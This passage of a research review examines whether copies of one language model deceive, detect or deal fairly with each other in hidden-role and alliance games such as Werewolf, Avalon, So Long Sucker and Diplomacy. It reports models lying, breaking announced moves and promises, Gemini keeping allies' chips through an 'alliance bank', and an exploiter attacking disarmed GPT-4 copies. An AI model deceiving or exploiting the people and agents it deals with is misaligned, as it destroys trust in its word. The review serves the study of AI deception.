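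What the villagers hear need not be a clever analysis of anyone's lies. With all six players alive, the Seer's first investigation finds a werewolf with probability 2/5. Otherwise it clears somebody, and two of the four players still under suspicion are werewolves, so a guess among them is right half the time. A village that believed the Seer completely and noticed nothing else would name a werewolf with probability

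2/5 + 3/5 × 1/2 = 7/10.

GPT-5-mini's first-day accuracy was 73% and GPT-4o's was 72%. This is an achievement, because a werewolf can claim to be the Seer and the models had to believe the right player. But it doesn't require any skill at recognizing a liar by how they talk.

The Seer may also explain why GPT-4o performed so differently in two studies. In Curvo's game, which had no Seer, its faithful players did worse than chance. In SocialGym, its villagers voted far better than chance and won 60% of their games against GPT-4o werewolves. The two games also differ in size and prompts, so the Seer is only the most likely reason. If so, discussion helps copies when they have a reliable fact to share, and may well hurt them when they don't.

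### Explaining a suspicion can help the liar

The view fares worst in Chameleon, where the hidden side won at least 90% of same-model games with every model, strong or weak. Some of that comes from the rules, which give the Chameleon's side an advantage of about 200 rating points when everyone moves at random, equivalent to winning roughly 76% of games. Much of the rest came from mistakes by the Chameleon's opponents.

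Five of the ten models stated the secret word as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named it in the discussion that followed in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained to the whole table, including the Chameleon, that all four clues pointed to rugby. In games where nobody had leaked the word as a clue, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if someone named it in the discussion, and 15% of the time if nobody did.

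GPT-5-mini was good at finding the liar, with 82% of its votes in the tournament going to the Chameleon, compared with 25% expected by chance. It still lost, because the reasons that persuaded the other players also revealed the word to the Chameleon. The prompt may have contributed. It lists the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but includes no warning to the others that the Chameleon reads what they write, though a person would probably not need one.

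A Seer who speaks up in Werewolf takes a similar risk, but can at least get a werewolf exiled the same day.

### Resistance, where size helps the spies

Random play gives the two sides of Resistance about equal chances of winning, so any imbalance comes from how the models play. Spies win more same-model games as model size increases, from 45% to 88% to 93% within the Gemma family and from 15% to 48% to 75% within Qwen3. This is the opposite of what the pooling view predicts, and the differences between the smallest and largest models are far too large to be due to chance.

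The tournament records suggest why. The larger models were better at getting spies onto missions but no better at keeping them off. A spy who leads a team wants a spy on it, and a randomly chosen team has one 79% of the time. Gemma3-4B's spies included one only 44% of the time, while Gemma3-27B's did so 74% of the time. When loyal players led, their teams included a spy 69% of the time with Gemma3-4B and 80% with Gemma3-27B.

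GPT-5-mini is the exception. Its loyal leaders included a spy on their teams only 43% of the time, and its spies won 33% of same-model games. But its loyal players still approved 73% of the teams that contained a spy, compared with 96% of the teams without one. GPT-4o's loyal leaders kept spies off their teams almost as well as GPT-5-mini's did, yet its spies won 67% of same-model games, so careful selection by loyal leaders is evidently not enough when spies lead the other teams.

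Discussion matters less here than in Werewolf. When He and colleagues removed discussion, the spies' win rate in mixed-model games rose from 59% to 70%. The players could still see who proposed whom, how everyone voted and which missions failed.

### Early attempts at Avalon

Researchers have used Avalon more than any of the other games to test whether models can work out who is on which side. The first attempts used GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI released in 2022. Light, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *AvalonBench*, gave it one seat in a five-player game, as a Good player with no special knowledge. Simple programs made the decisions in the other four seats. GPT-3.5's side won 22.2% of its games, while a program in the same seat won 38.2%. (Light and colleagues report 30 games with GPT-3.5, and 22.2% of 30 is not a whole number, so the figure is approximate at best.)

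The main trouble was that GPT-3.5 didn't turn its judgments of players' sides into sensible votes and proposals. It judged sides correctly 60.7% of the time without discussion and 76.0% with discussion, slightly better than the program's 71.8%. Some of these judgments were easy, because Evil players at the time often announced that they were Evil, although their prompt told them not to.

Light and colleagues then put GPT-3.5 in every seat for 60 games, and Evil won 83.3% of them. Evil won 29 games by sabotaging three quests. The Good side completed three quests in the other 31, but under Avalon's full rules Evil then gets one chance to name Merlin, the Good player who knows who is Evil. Evil named Merlin correctly in 21 of those games. Random guesses among the three Good players would have been right in about ten, so the Good side, like the majority in Chameleon, had given away too much by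 talking.

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023) found the same result in six-player games in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*. Merlin and Percival, the players with special knowledge, shared too much of it in the first round, and the ordinary Good players had the most trouble working out whom to trust. Both sides ran on GPT-3.5, but before speaking, one side also summarised the history, analysed who the others might be, planned, and learned from earlier games.

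The better-equipped players won nine of ten games as Good, and six of ten without the analysis step. The drop fits the pooling view, but a difference of three games could easily be luck. The same players also won all ten games as Evil, so the extra steps improved play in general and did not especially help detection.

### Using evidence as it builds up

Pooling only works if players can combine evidence from several rounds, and small models seem to be bad at this. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* includes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B labels each Avalon player as Good or Evil after one, two or three missions. Before training, the model's accuracy fell as it got more evidence, from about 58% after the first mission to 48% after the second and 41% after the third. After the researchers trained it on this task, with rewards for correct labels,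 its accuracy was 71%, 85% and 80%. These figures come from a single training run, but the same model's results in Werewolf follow the same pattern.

GRAIL, a system by Rahimirad and colleagues, instead uses a small neural network outside the language model to keep a running estimate of the probability that each player is Evil, based on the parties, votes and quest results so far. The network was trained on records of more than 100,000 human games, without their dialogue. Another step then adjusts the estimates to fit the rule that exactly two players are Evil.

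In GRAIL, the language model reads the chat and rates each player only as more suspicious, less suspicious or unchanged. That rating moves the player's starting probability of being Evil up or down from 50%, slightly early in the game and more later. GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely Good than Evil, and the language model writes speeches consistent with that decision.

In two sets of 20 games, GPT-4.1 filled all six seats and the Evil players used ReCon, a prompting method that has the model think about the other players' perspectives before it speaks. The Good players won 15% of games when they also used ReCon and 45% when they used GRAIL. A difference of three wins to nine would be weak evidence by itself, but Rahimirad and colleagues also switched the Good players from ReCon to GRAIL one at a time, and the win rate went from 15% to 20%, 20%, 40% and 45%. Against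 an Evil team of o4-mini, the same switches raised it from 25% to 90%.

DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that reasons at length before it answers, does almost as well without such help. Its Good team won 35% of games against the ReCon Evil team. It matched GRAIL exactly against the Evil teams of o4-mini and of its own copies, winning 70% against the copies. A Good team that moved at random won no games, even against random Evil players, so that 70% is strong evidence that capable copies can find the liars among them, at least in a game with failed quests to reason from. Players can also infer a lot from the record of the game without reading the chat. GRAIL still won 75% of its games without the language model's suspicions when it ran on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

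One result in the same study gives some support to the first view. When Rahimirad and colleagues let Llama models play without GRAIL, the version with 405 billion weights won less often than the one with 70 billion. In the chat logs, the larger model's Good players gave in to Evil players who asked to join the party.

Xu, Meng and colleagues, in *CSP4SDG*, give the language model even less to do, using it only to translate the transcript into a list of facts, claims and suspicions. A solver then deletes every possible assignment of roles that contradicts the facts. It scores the rest, multiplying by a large factor for each claim that fits and adding a little for each suspicion that fits. The researchers tested the solver on Avalon games between people, from the viewpoint of an ordinary Good player and in games where no Good player lied about a role. On average, it gave a player's true role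 60% probability, compared with 33% for random guessing and 13% for a language model working alone.

The 13% score is too low to be much evidence about lie detection, because a player who knew their own role and was wrong about all five others would score one in six, or 17%. The language model apparently failed to use even the role it had been given. Showing it the solver's answers didn't help from this viewpoint either, as it then scored 12%.

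### Reading the talk itself

Current models do much better than that. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models take the viewpoint of one Good player in each of 25 five-player games and name both Evil players at the end. Random guessing would get about four games right. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 18, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 14, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst with 12. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 12 to 18 after training on other games from the same collection.

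Dialogue mattered more in this collection than it did for GRAIL. Quest results alone identify the two Evil players in only 12 of the 250 games, so Saad and colleagues credit the dialogue with most of the evidence. The way they made the games weakens this as a claim about lie detection. No player was trying to win. A program decided the quest results in advance and made every proposal pass, which left less to learn from the votes. Language models then wrote each speech to fit an assigned tactic and skill level, and the least skilled liars were supposed to contradict themselves.

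The trained detectors were less successful against human liars. In 20 Avalon games between people, they named exactly the right pair in 20% to 47% of games, while untrained Qwen3-8B did so in 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt. GRAIL won 67% of 15 games against human Evil players, compared with 27% for o4-mini, but its beliefs about who was Evil never became as confident as they did against language models, and the chat helped it more. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deceiving than the models were. Detection among copies may therefore succeed partly because the models lie poorly.

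## The view that copies deceive each other less than they deceive other models

A third view is that a model may deceive and exploit other models but still deal fairly with its own copies. If so, mixed-model games overstate how much copies deceive each other. In most games so far, a copy lies because its role requires it, so a werewolf's lies are little evidence of how copies would treat one another if no role called for lying.

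A copy could deceive other copies less because it knows they are copies and expects them to return the favour. It could also do so because they are too hard to fool, in which case it would treat any strong opponent the same way. Only the first explanation depends on the other players being copies, and the two are hard to tell apart.

The evidence comes from games of alliance and betrayal, in which all players have the same goal and nobody has a secret role.

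### The bank and the rotation

John Nash and three other game theorists devised So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players each start with chips of their own colour and take turns placing one on a pile. A player whose chip matches the one below it captures the pile. The player who moves can often choose who goes next, and so can give another player a turn as a favour. Anyone who runs out of chips must get one from another player or leave the game. The last player left wins, and *So Long Sucker* (2024), a study of the endgame, notes that the winner may have no chips.

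Players therefore need allies to survive, but allies can't share a win. If two allies outlast the others, one must eliminate the other to win, so each has a reason to attack first. Attacking an ally doesn't require a lie, since a player who offers to cooperate "until Yellow is out" and attacks only after that hasn't broken a promise.

The developer lout332 presented the experiment in *Which AI Lies Best?*, an online discussion of the results. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 146 games against one another. They sent public messages and could also record private thoughts. According to the write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, Gemini offered to hold its allies' chips "for safekeeping" in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. It then announced that the bank was closed and kept the chips.

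In another 16 games, four copies of Gemini played each other. They never used the phrase "alliance bank" and instead talked about a "rotation protocol", an agreement to take turns fairly, which they mentioned 377 times according to the write-up. The write-up concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects cooperation in return and exploits players it finds weak.

The raw counts aren't comparable, because there were far more mixed-model games, but each same-model game had four Geminis talking. Dividing each count by the number of Gemini seats, 146 in mixed-model games and 64 in same-model games, adjusts for both differences.

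| Mentions per Gemini seat | Against other models | Among copies |
|---|---|---|
| "Alliance bank" | 0.16 | 0 |
| "Rotation" | 0.08 | 5.9 |
| "Gaslighting" phrases | 1.6 | about 0 |

The difference in mentions of "rotation" is too large to be explained by repetition alone. Copies read each other's messages and pick up each other's wording, so the 377 mentions might come from only 16 proposals, one per game. Even so, 16 games with a rotation would be a real change from 146 games with 12 mentions in total.

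The missing bank is weaker evidence because mentions of it aren't independent. A single swindle uses the phrase when the bank opens and again when it closes. At the mixed-game rate, 64 seats would produce about ten mentions, and if those were independent, there would hardly ever be none. But if all 23 mentions came from, say, six games, 64 seats would contain no bank about 7% of the time by chance.

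The "gaslighting" count means less than its name suggests. The write-up lists four of Gemini's favourite phrases: "look at the board" (89 times), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). These add up to exactly 237, the number of gaslighting phrases it reports. All four can be perfectly honest. "You're hallucinating" may often have been true, because people who played against the models online complained that they described captures that hadn't happened. (The developer replied that the public version used lighter models, and that the research games had been checked for this.)

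The write-up also cites the copies' even win rates of about 25% each. Only one player wins each game, so four identical players average 25% whether they keep all their promises or none.

It is harder to tell whether the rotation was sincere. All 16 games were supposed to end with one survivor, so the turn-taking had to stop at some point. "Blue you're up next to keep our perfect rotation going" could be a sincere offer, or it could be a way to keep Blue calm until the right moment, as effective as a bank. The write-up doesn't describe how these games ended. It reports a total of 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public messages, but doesn't give the number for games among copies, which would be much better evidence than any phrase count.

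### Who Gemini thought it was playing

Even if Gemini did treat its copies better, it may have been acting out of caution, since the opponents differed in skill as well as identity. The write-up calls the other models weaker, but this is true only of long games. In short games, with three chips each, Gemini won 9% and GPT-OSS won 67%. In long games, with seven chips each, Gemini won 90% according to the original write-up and 70% according to the later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. The later figures for long games are all multiples of ten, so they may come from as few as ten games.

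The later version also covers 605 completed games in which a person faced three models. People won 88% of them. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times, although Gemini 3 Flash played in at least 256 of these games. That is about 0.02 mentions per Gemini seat, compared with 0.16 in the games between models. The write-up suggests that the models either adapted to people or left the game too early to set up a bank. Either way, the bank nearly vanished in games against people, who aren't copies of Gemini, so its absence isn't evidence of a special regard for copies.

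A reader asked whether the players could see which models they were up against, and the developer replied that the names were shown and that the models adjusted to them. If so, Gemini could have recognised its copies, but no copy quoted from the 16 games remarks that the others are also Gemini. In the published excerpts, Gemini's private thoughts refer to players by colour, as in "Yellow is weak. I should ally with Blue".

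Another explanation doesn't require Gemini to recognize its copies. Gemini may propose a rotation to any player, and perhaps only other Geminis agree to it. Copies would then keep discussing the rotation for much of the chat, while in games with other models the proposal would be dropped after one message.

Other critics complained that the write-up read as if a language model had written it. lout332 admitted using one for the text of the page, but said that a program had collected the data and a person had reviewed the phrase analysis. The full logs are public, so anyone can count the broken promises in the 16 games.

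### Copies that announce one thing and do another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often copies of one model announced one move and made another in six classic games from economics. In each game, five copies played ten rounds. Each round, a copy wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, heard their announcements and then made its actual move. The copies did not have to lie, and their announcements were not binding. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and each played every game 20 times.

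Some of these groups were honest, but the results don't support the view that copies are generally honest with each other. In Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, Claude's copies never broke an announcement. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, they broke 62% of their announcements. GPT-5.2's copies broke between 15% and 97%, depending on the game, and Llama's between 10% and 99%. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

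Most of that lying fooled nobody, and some of it did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2's copies kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 points. After every round the copies rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.2's ratings stayed between 1.0 and 1.2. Llama's copies broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which gave each of them 2.99 points. Breaking an announcement is therefore not always an attempt to take advantage of someone, so counting broken announcements doesn't measure how many copies were victims.

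Copies often became more honest when a game was repeated. In the Diner's Dilemma, all of Claude's copies broke their word in the first round, before they had seen any results. In the second round 6% did, and in later rounds between 12% and 28% did. In a game of contributions to a shared pool, the rate of broken promises fell from at least 97% to below 10% for both GPT-5.2 and Claude. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than a third. The declines therefore look like a response to what worked in a particular game. If the copies had a settled attitude of honesty towards each other, it would have shown in the first round, but they were least honest then in both games where the rate fell.

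Shi and colleagues also had different models play together, and found that some treat an announcement as binding and others don't. Models that relied on announcements earned less than models that didn't. The gap appeared in the first round, before any player had seen another keep or break its word, and lasted for all ten rounds. This fits the idea that models have fixed habits better than the idea that they assess their opponents. The habits produce unequal earnings in mixed groups but not among copies, which all treat an announcement the same way.

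One-round games remove even the threat of retaliation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) collected 20,428 cases in which a model didn't do what it had publicly announced, across nine models including Gemini 3 Flash.

Copies don't reliably cooperate when they can't talk, either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of copies decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The cooperation rate was 100% for Claude, 96% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. Gemini's figure fits its rotation in So Long Sucker, though Gemini may simply be cooperative in general.

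### Diplomacy among copies

Diplomacy is a richer test because its players make and break promises over many turns. Meta's CICERO reached human-level play in 2022. Meta designed it to send messages that matched its planned moves, but it could change its plans afterwards. Park and colleagues later described games in which it went back on agreements. CICERO played as the only AI among people, so these games provide no evidence about how copies treat each other.

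Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, had one model play all seven powers. They also changed the rules so that peace could pay. In the ordinary game, players fight over supply centres, the territories that support armies, and the first to hold 18 wins. In the new version, each player earns points every winter equal to

supply centres held − military units on the board,

and the game ends after a fixed number of years without a single winner. A power with five centres and five armies earns nothing, and one that disbands three of those armies earns three points. It also becomes easy to invade.

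The researchers scored each group by the geometric mean of its seven players' average yearly points, so one player doing very badly greatly lowers the group's score. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random. GPT-4's copies did best, mostly by disarming together.

This is some of the better evidence for fair dealing among copies, because disarmed neighbours are tempting targets and caution wouldn't explain sparing them. But GPT-4 may have been just as peaceful towards other models, which these games didn't test. It may also have been unable to exploit its neighbours. When Mukobi and colleagues prompted language models to exploit the other players, the models were much worse at it than a program trained for Diplomacy.

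That program showed how fragile the peace was. An "exploiter" played as GPT-4 until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, then let the trained program choose its moves and seized their centres. Near the end it switched back to GPT-4 and disarmed to collect points. A single exploiter could profit among six ordinary copies. The copies kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had begun to attack, and they failed to organise a defence. GPT-4's copies were therefore easy to fool, and their peace lasted because none of them tried to fool the others.

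Copies of the same models took far more supply centres from one another under the ordinary rules than in the welfare version. The payoffs can explain this change, but the opponents' identity can't, because the opponents were copies in both cases.

Mukobi and colleagues measured only the seizing of centres, which isn't the same as breaking a promise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured broken promises, but not among copies. The model under study played France against six opponents run by small, fixed models. Over eight games per model, one instance of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

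| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| To defend or not attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To attack together | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support another's units | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Kimi-K2 made many more offers of joint attacks, which every model broke often, but that accounts for little of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%. Model size didn't explain the ranking.

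Some of these breaches were probably mistakes. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Support orders are among the hardest to write correctly, which may partly explain why promises of support were broken so often.

Mistral-Small played the nearest thing to a game among copies, since the standard opponent, Devstral-Small, is a model of the same size from the same company. Judging by its mix of promise types, Mistral-Small broke about 46% of its promises, a larger share than Gemini and about the same as Qwen3. This gives no sign that playing against a related model made it more honest. But the prompts that Duffy and colleagues print identify players only by country, such as Germany or Italy, so Mistral-Small had no way of knowing that it was playing against a related model.

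Two of their games suggest that Kimi-K2 is more cautious towards a strong opponent. As France, it threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small, got every concession it asked for and invaded anyway. As Turkey, it faced a Russia played by o3, a stronger OpenAI model. It gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended the city, and after its elimination it passed o3 useful information. Kimi-K2 evidently didn't need to see a model's name to behave differently. But these are single games, and Kimi-K2 was winning as France and under attack as Turkey, so its position on the board may explain the difference just as well as its opponent's skill.

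### Separating fairness from caution

Changing what players believe about their opponents, without changing the opponents, would help to settle this. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) did something similar. It paired different models in a game of contributions to a shared pool, and told them they were playing against either themselves or "another AI agent". The label changed contributions in five or six of the nine combinations of prompts, by at most four points. With a prompt that stressed the common good, most of the models gave less when they believed they faced themselves, and with a selfish prompt they gave more. So a model can respond to being told that it faces a copy, but the direction depends on its instructions. The game also measures generosity rather than honesty, because a player can contribute little without deceiving anyone.

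A proper test in So Long Sucker would pit Gemini 3 Flash against its own copies, a different model that plays equally well, and a weaker model. Equal skill is easy to check because equally skilled models should win equally often in mixed games of the same length. The players would see the models' true names in some games, false names in others, and no names in the rest.

If Gemini is fair because it identifies the other players as copies, it should break fewer promises whenever they are labeled "Gemini", even when the label is false. If it is only being cautious, it should treat an equally strong but different model as well as it treats a copy, and should cheat a copy that starts with fewer chips. If copies simply tend to accept each other's proposals, Gemini should still break fewer promises to copies when the players have no names, but not to a different model, however strong.

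A test of this view should count how often players break explicit promises when doing so would benefit them. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 35% and 50%, roughly the gap between Gemini and Kimi-K2 in Diplomacy, requires about 170 independent promises in each condition. Promises within one game aren't independent, so sixteen games would probably be too few.

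## The view that the hidden side often wins without deceiving anyone

A werewolf can win without anybody believing a lie. The villagers may vote badly for other reasons, they may be unlucky, or the rules may give them too few chances. In SocialGym, werewolves won most of their games even without discussion. On this view, win rates among copies can't show how well a model lies, so a study has to find out what the other players believe.

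### Asking the players what they believe

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces a benchmark called AmongUs-X. It covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 text games of Among Us, 1,920 of them same-model and 6,798 mixed-model. Each game has four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, or by surviving until time runs out with the crew's tasks unfinished. Neither strictly requires persuading anyone.

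The benchmark relies on belief elicitation. Twice in every meeting, once before anyone speaks and once between the discussion and the vote, each player privately gives the probability that each other player is an impostor and says how likely it is to vote for them. For the 11 open-weight models, a second method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word after the question "Is this player the impostor?"

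Comparing the two rounds of answers shows what changed during the discussion. Suppose Ben is the impostor, and three crewmates put his probability at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before the discussion and at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 after it. His "deceptive efficacy", one of eight measures, is the average fall in suspicion, (−0.1 + 0 − 0.2)/3 = −0.1. It is negative because the crewmates suspected him more, on average, after the discussion.

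| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection | How close a player's probabilities are to the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | How far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting |
| Social influence | How far the other players' voting intentions move during a meeting |
| Belief volatility | How far a player's own suspicions move |
| Consensus | Whether one side's votes gather on a single target |
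| Alibi grounding | Whether the rooms a player claims to have visited match the record |
| Coordination | Whether teammates spread out over the map and support each other's stories |
| Objective and survival | How many kills or tasks a player completes, combined with how long it survives |

Some of the names overstate what is measured. A player's social influence, for example, is measured as the whole shift among the other players, whoever caused it.

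### Impostors who won under growing suspicion

In the same-model games, average deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21 models, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Impostors still won about 26% of these games. Mirakhor's text also gives 33%, which doesn't fit the tables. Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won by killing and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

The number of impostors made a large difference. In the table below, the detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of the crewmates' probabilities. The last column is the score of a crewmate who suspects everyone equally at the start of the game. With one impostor among four other players, that score is 1 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.81.

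| Crewmates and impostors | Games won by impostors | Deceptive efficacy | Detection score | Score for equal suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.5% | −0.090 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 5 and 1 | 7.7% | −0.109 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 and 2 | 54.4% | −0.059 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 and 2 | 34.8% | −0.053 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The mixed-model games also suggest that the rules strongly affect which side wins. In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other in both roles, the crew came out ahead whichever model played it.

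But the last two columns complicate Mirakhor's conclusion. With two impostors, the crewmates did no better than someone who suspects everyone equally. An impostor in such a group only has to keep the crew from working out who the impostors are. It can do that without lowering anyone's suspicion, and deceptive efficacy doesn't measure that kind of success.

A rise in suspicion doesn't prove that a lie failed, either. If Dov says he saw Ben leave the room where the body was, suspicion of Ben will grow, but a good lie may keep it from growing further. To judge the lie, we would need to know how much suspicion would have grown in the same meeting if Ben had kept quiet, and AmongUs-X doesn't make that comparison.

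The program probably also made lying harder, even though it helps the impostor lie. After a kill, it supplies the impostor with a false alibi. At the meeting, it offers a choice of three lies and sends back speeches that give the impostor away. But it also checks players' claims about where they were against the game's records, and can add "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts. An impostor who uses the suggested alibi may therefore set off a lie detector that ordinary players don't have. This could largely explain why suspicion rose for every model.

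### Ratings and what they track

Mirakhor's other main finding is about the ratings of 20 models in the mixed-model games. Each model has one rating per side, the logarithm of its odds of winning on that side. A model that wins half its games as an impostor gets an impostor rating of 0, and one that wins 80% gets ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

Crewmate ratings correlated with detection scores (0.81) and with consensus (0.83). Impostor ratings correlated less with deceptive efficacy (0.22) than with the measure that combines kills and survival (0.47). If these correlations are right, the high impostor ratings of newer models in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's study may reflect better killing and hiding as much as better lying.

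This contrast is weaker than it looks. With only 20 models, the 95% margin around 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, which includes 0.47. The measure of kills and survival is also close to the definition of winning, since impostors win by killing crewmates while staying alive. When Mirakhor used two other rating methods, which account for opponents' strength, the correlation between crewmate ratings and detection fell to 0.44 and 0.48. The correlation between impostor ratings and deceptive efficacy was 0.19 and 0.17.

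In the same-model games, Mirakhor's correlation table gives 0.65 between impostors' win rates and deceptive efficacy, slightly more than the 0.60 for kills and survival, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as essentially flat. The averages published for each model confirm that models whose impostors attracted less extra suspicion won more often. That doesn't prove they lied better, because their listeners were copies of the same model and may have been bad at detecting lies.

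### Vague talk in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger studied how players worded their deception and whether deceiving helped. They ran 1,100 games among Llama copies, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. A Gemini model labelled what the players said in meetings. Of the statements it counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to classify.

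None of these types predicted which side won. Each additional equivocation left the odds of winning unchanged (odds ratio 1.00). The odds ratio for falsehoods was 0.82, but chance could easily explain the difference from 1. The number of impostors mattered much more, as in AmongUs-X, and crews that ejected more players won more often. The amount of talk made almost no difference.

This fits the view, though the labels are rather crude. The published list of labels has no entry for an honest remark, and a crewmate who saw nothing will also sound vague. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of 50 test statements, but a coder who always answered "equivocation" might do about as well if those statements resembled the rest.

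Equivocation was also more frequent in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure, but these games also have more meetings, and so more statements of most kinds. The lack of a link with winning does not show that vagueness is useless, because impostors may turn vague when they are already in trouble, which would hide any benefit.

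### Winning while giving the role away

Secret Hitler has the most striking mismatch between winning and deceiving. In the five-player version, three Liberals face a Fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If they are elected, the president draws three policy cards, discards one and passes the other two to the chancellor, who enacts one. The fascist side wins if six fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected chancellor after three have been. The Liberals win if five liberal policies are enacted or Hitler is killed.

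*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested five language models, each in games with four simple programs rather than copies of itself. The models won between 80% and 97% of their games as Hitler, but only 24% to 59% as the ordinary Fascist. Experienced people playing one another won 55% and 58% in these roles. Bauer's explanation is that Hitler's best strategy is to be the most agreeable player, and chat models tend to be agreeable anyway. The ordinary Fascist has to manipulate others more actively.

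After each round, Llama 3.3 70B read the game so far and guessed the model's role. A wrong guess or "unknown" counted as successful deception. By this measure, the two models trained to reason at length, Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B, were less successful at deception than the others. Private reasoning from both sometimes appeared in the public chat, in some cases because a length limit cut it off before it had formally ended. Yet R1 Distill won more often than any other model in every role, including 97% of its games as Hitler.

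The hidden player may have gotten away with confessing in the chat because its opponents trust or distrust players according to a reputation score based on actions, such as the policies a player enacts. Copies of a language model would read the chat, so a confession would probably hurt the hidden player much more.

### A player who wants to be voted out

*Triadic Werewolf* tests whether werewolves can reason about somebody else's deception. Copies of one model play two werewolves, a Doctor, six villagers and a Jester. If the Jester is voted out, it wins and everyone else loses. A werewolf knows its partner, so if any other player looks guilty, it should consider that that player may be the Jester and vote for someone else.

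The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, the villagers 22 and the werewolves five. Three models each played ten games with notes that the Jester had kept from earlier games and ten without. The Jester won six or seven of the ten games in four of these six combinations, and three and four in the other two. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 13 of 20 games, even though their prompt warned that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

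The public discussion revealed little about who the Jester was. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random. The werewolves had one extra fact, that the Jester wasn't a werewolf, but they seem to have made little use of it.

With another villager in the Jester's place, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% when a Jester was present. Exiling players at random would win at most about 30% of games without a Jester, so the villagers clearly learned something. This also counts against the idea that copies need a Seer to catch a liar. But exiling whoever looked most suspicious was probably enough to win, and the same habit hurt the villagers badly once one player wanted to look suspicious. So winning every game doesn't show that they understood what the liars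 were trying to do.

### Skill at lying and willingness to lie

Like The Traitors, all of these games assign the roles, so they measure how well a model deceives when instructed to, not whether it would deceive otherwise. A model that tends to avoid deception may look unskilled because it plays its role weakly or confesses.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets its five players secretly choose, before each of three missions, whether to be a cooperator or a defector. During the mission, they pass around a hand of cards and each secretly plays one, which may help or harm the mission. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage unless the cooperators correctly accuse one of them. Cooperators sometimes draw only bad cards, so a harmful card is weak evidence that someone defected. The same rules are used in ten stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance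 company.

Twelve models played more than 1,000 games, with five different models in each, so no model played against copies of itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time, GPT-4o 88%, Gemma3-27B 53% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. When Claude did defect, it succeeded more often than any other model, so it was apparently the best at deceiving despite being the least willing to do it.

Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open-weight models altered to refuse fewer requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at achieving their goals.

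The estimate of Claude's skill rests on only about 60 cases, or 5% of the roughly 1,250 missions each model gets in a thousand games. If the stories came up equally often, more than 90% of Claude's defections were in two of them, the fantasy quest and a story about criminals. Defectors in the criminal story seem to help undercover police, so choosing that side isn't necessarily unethical.

Willingness to cooperate also varied with the story. Gemma3-27B cooperated in every insurance mission but in only 12% of the policing missions. Because the game rewards players for defecting, a model's choices show what it will do for that reward in that story, and it may behave differently in other situations.

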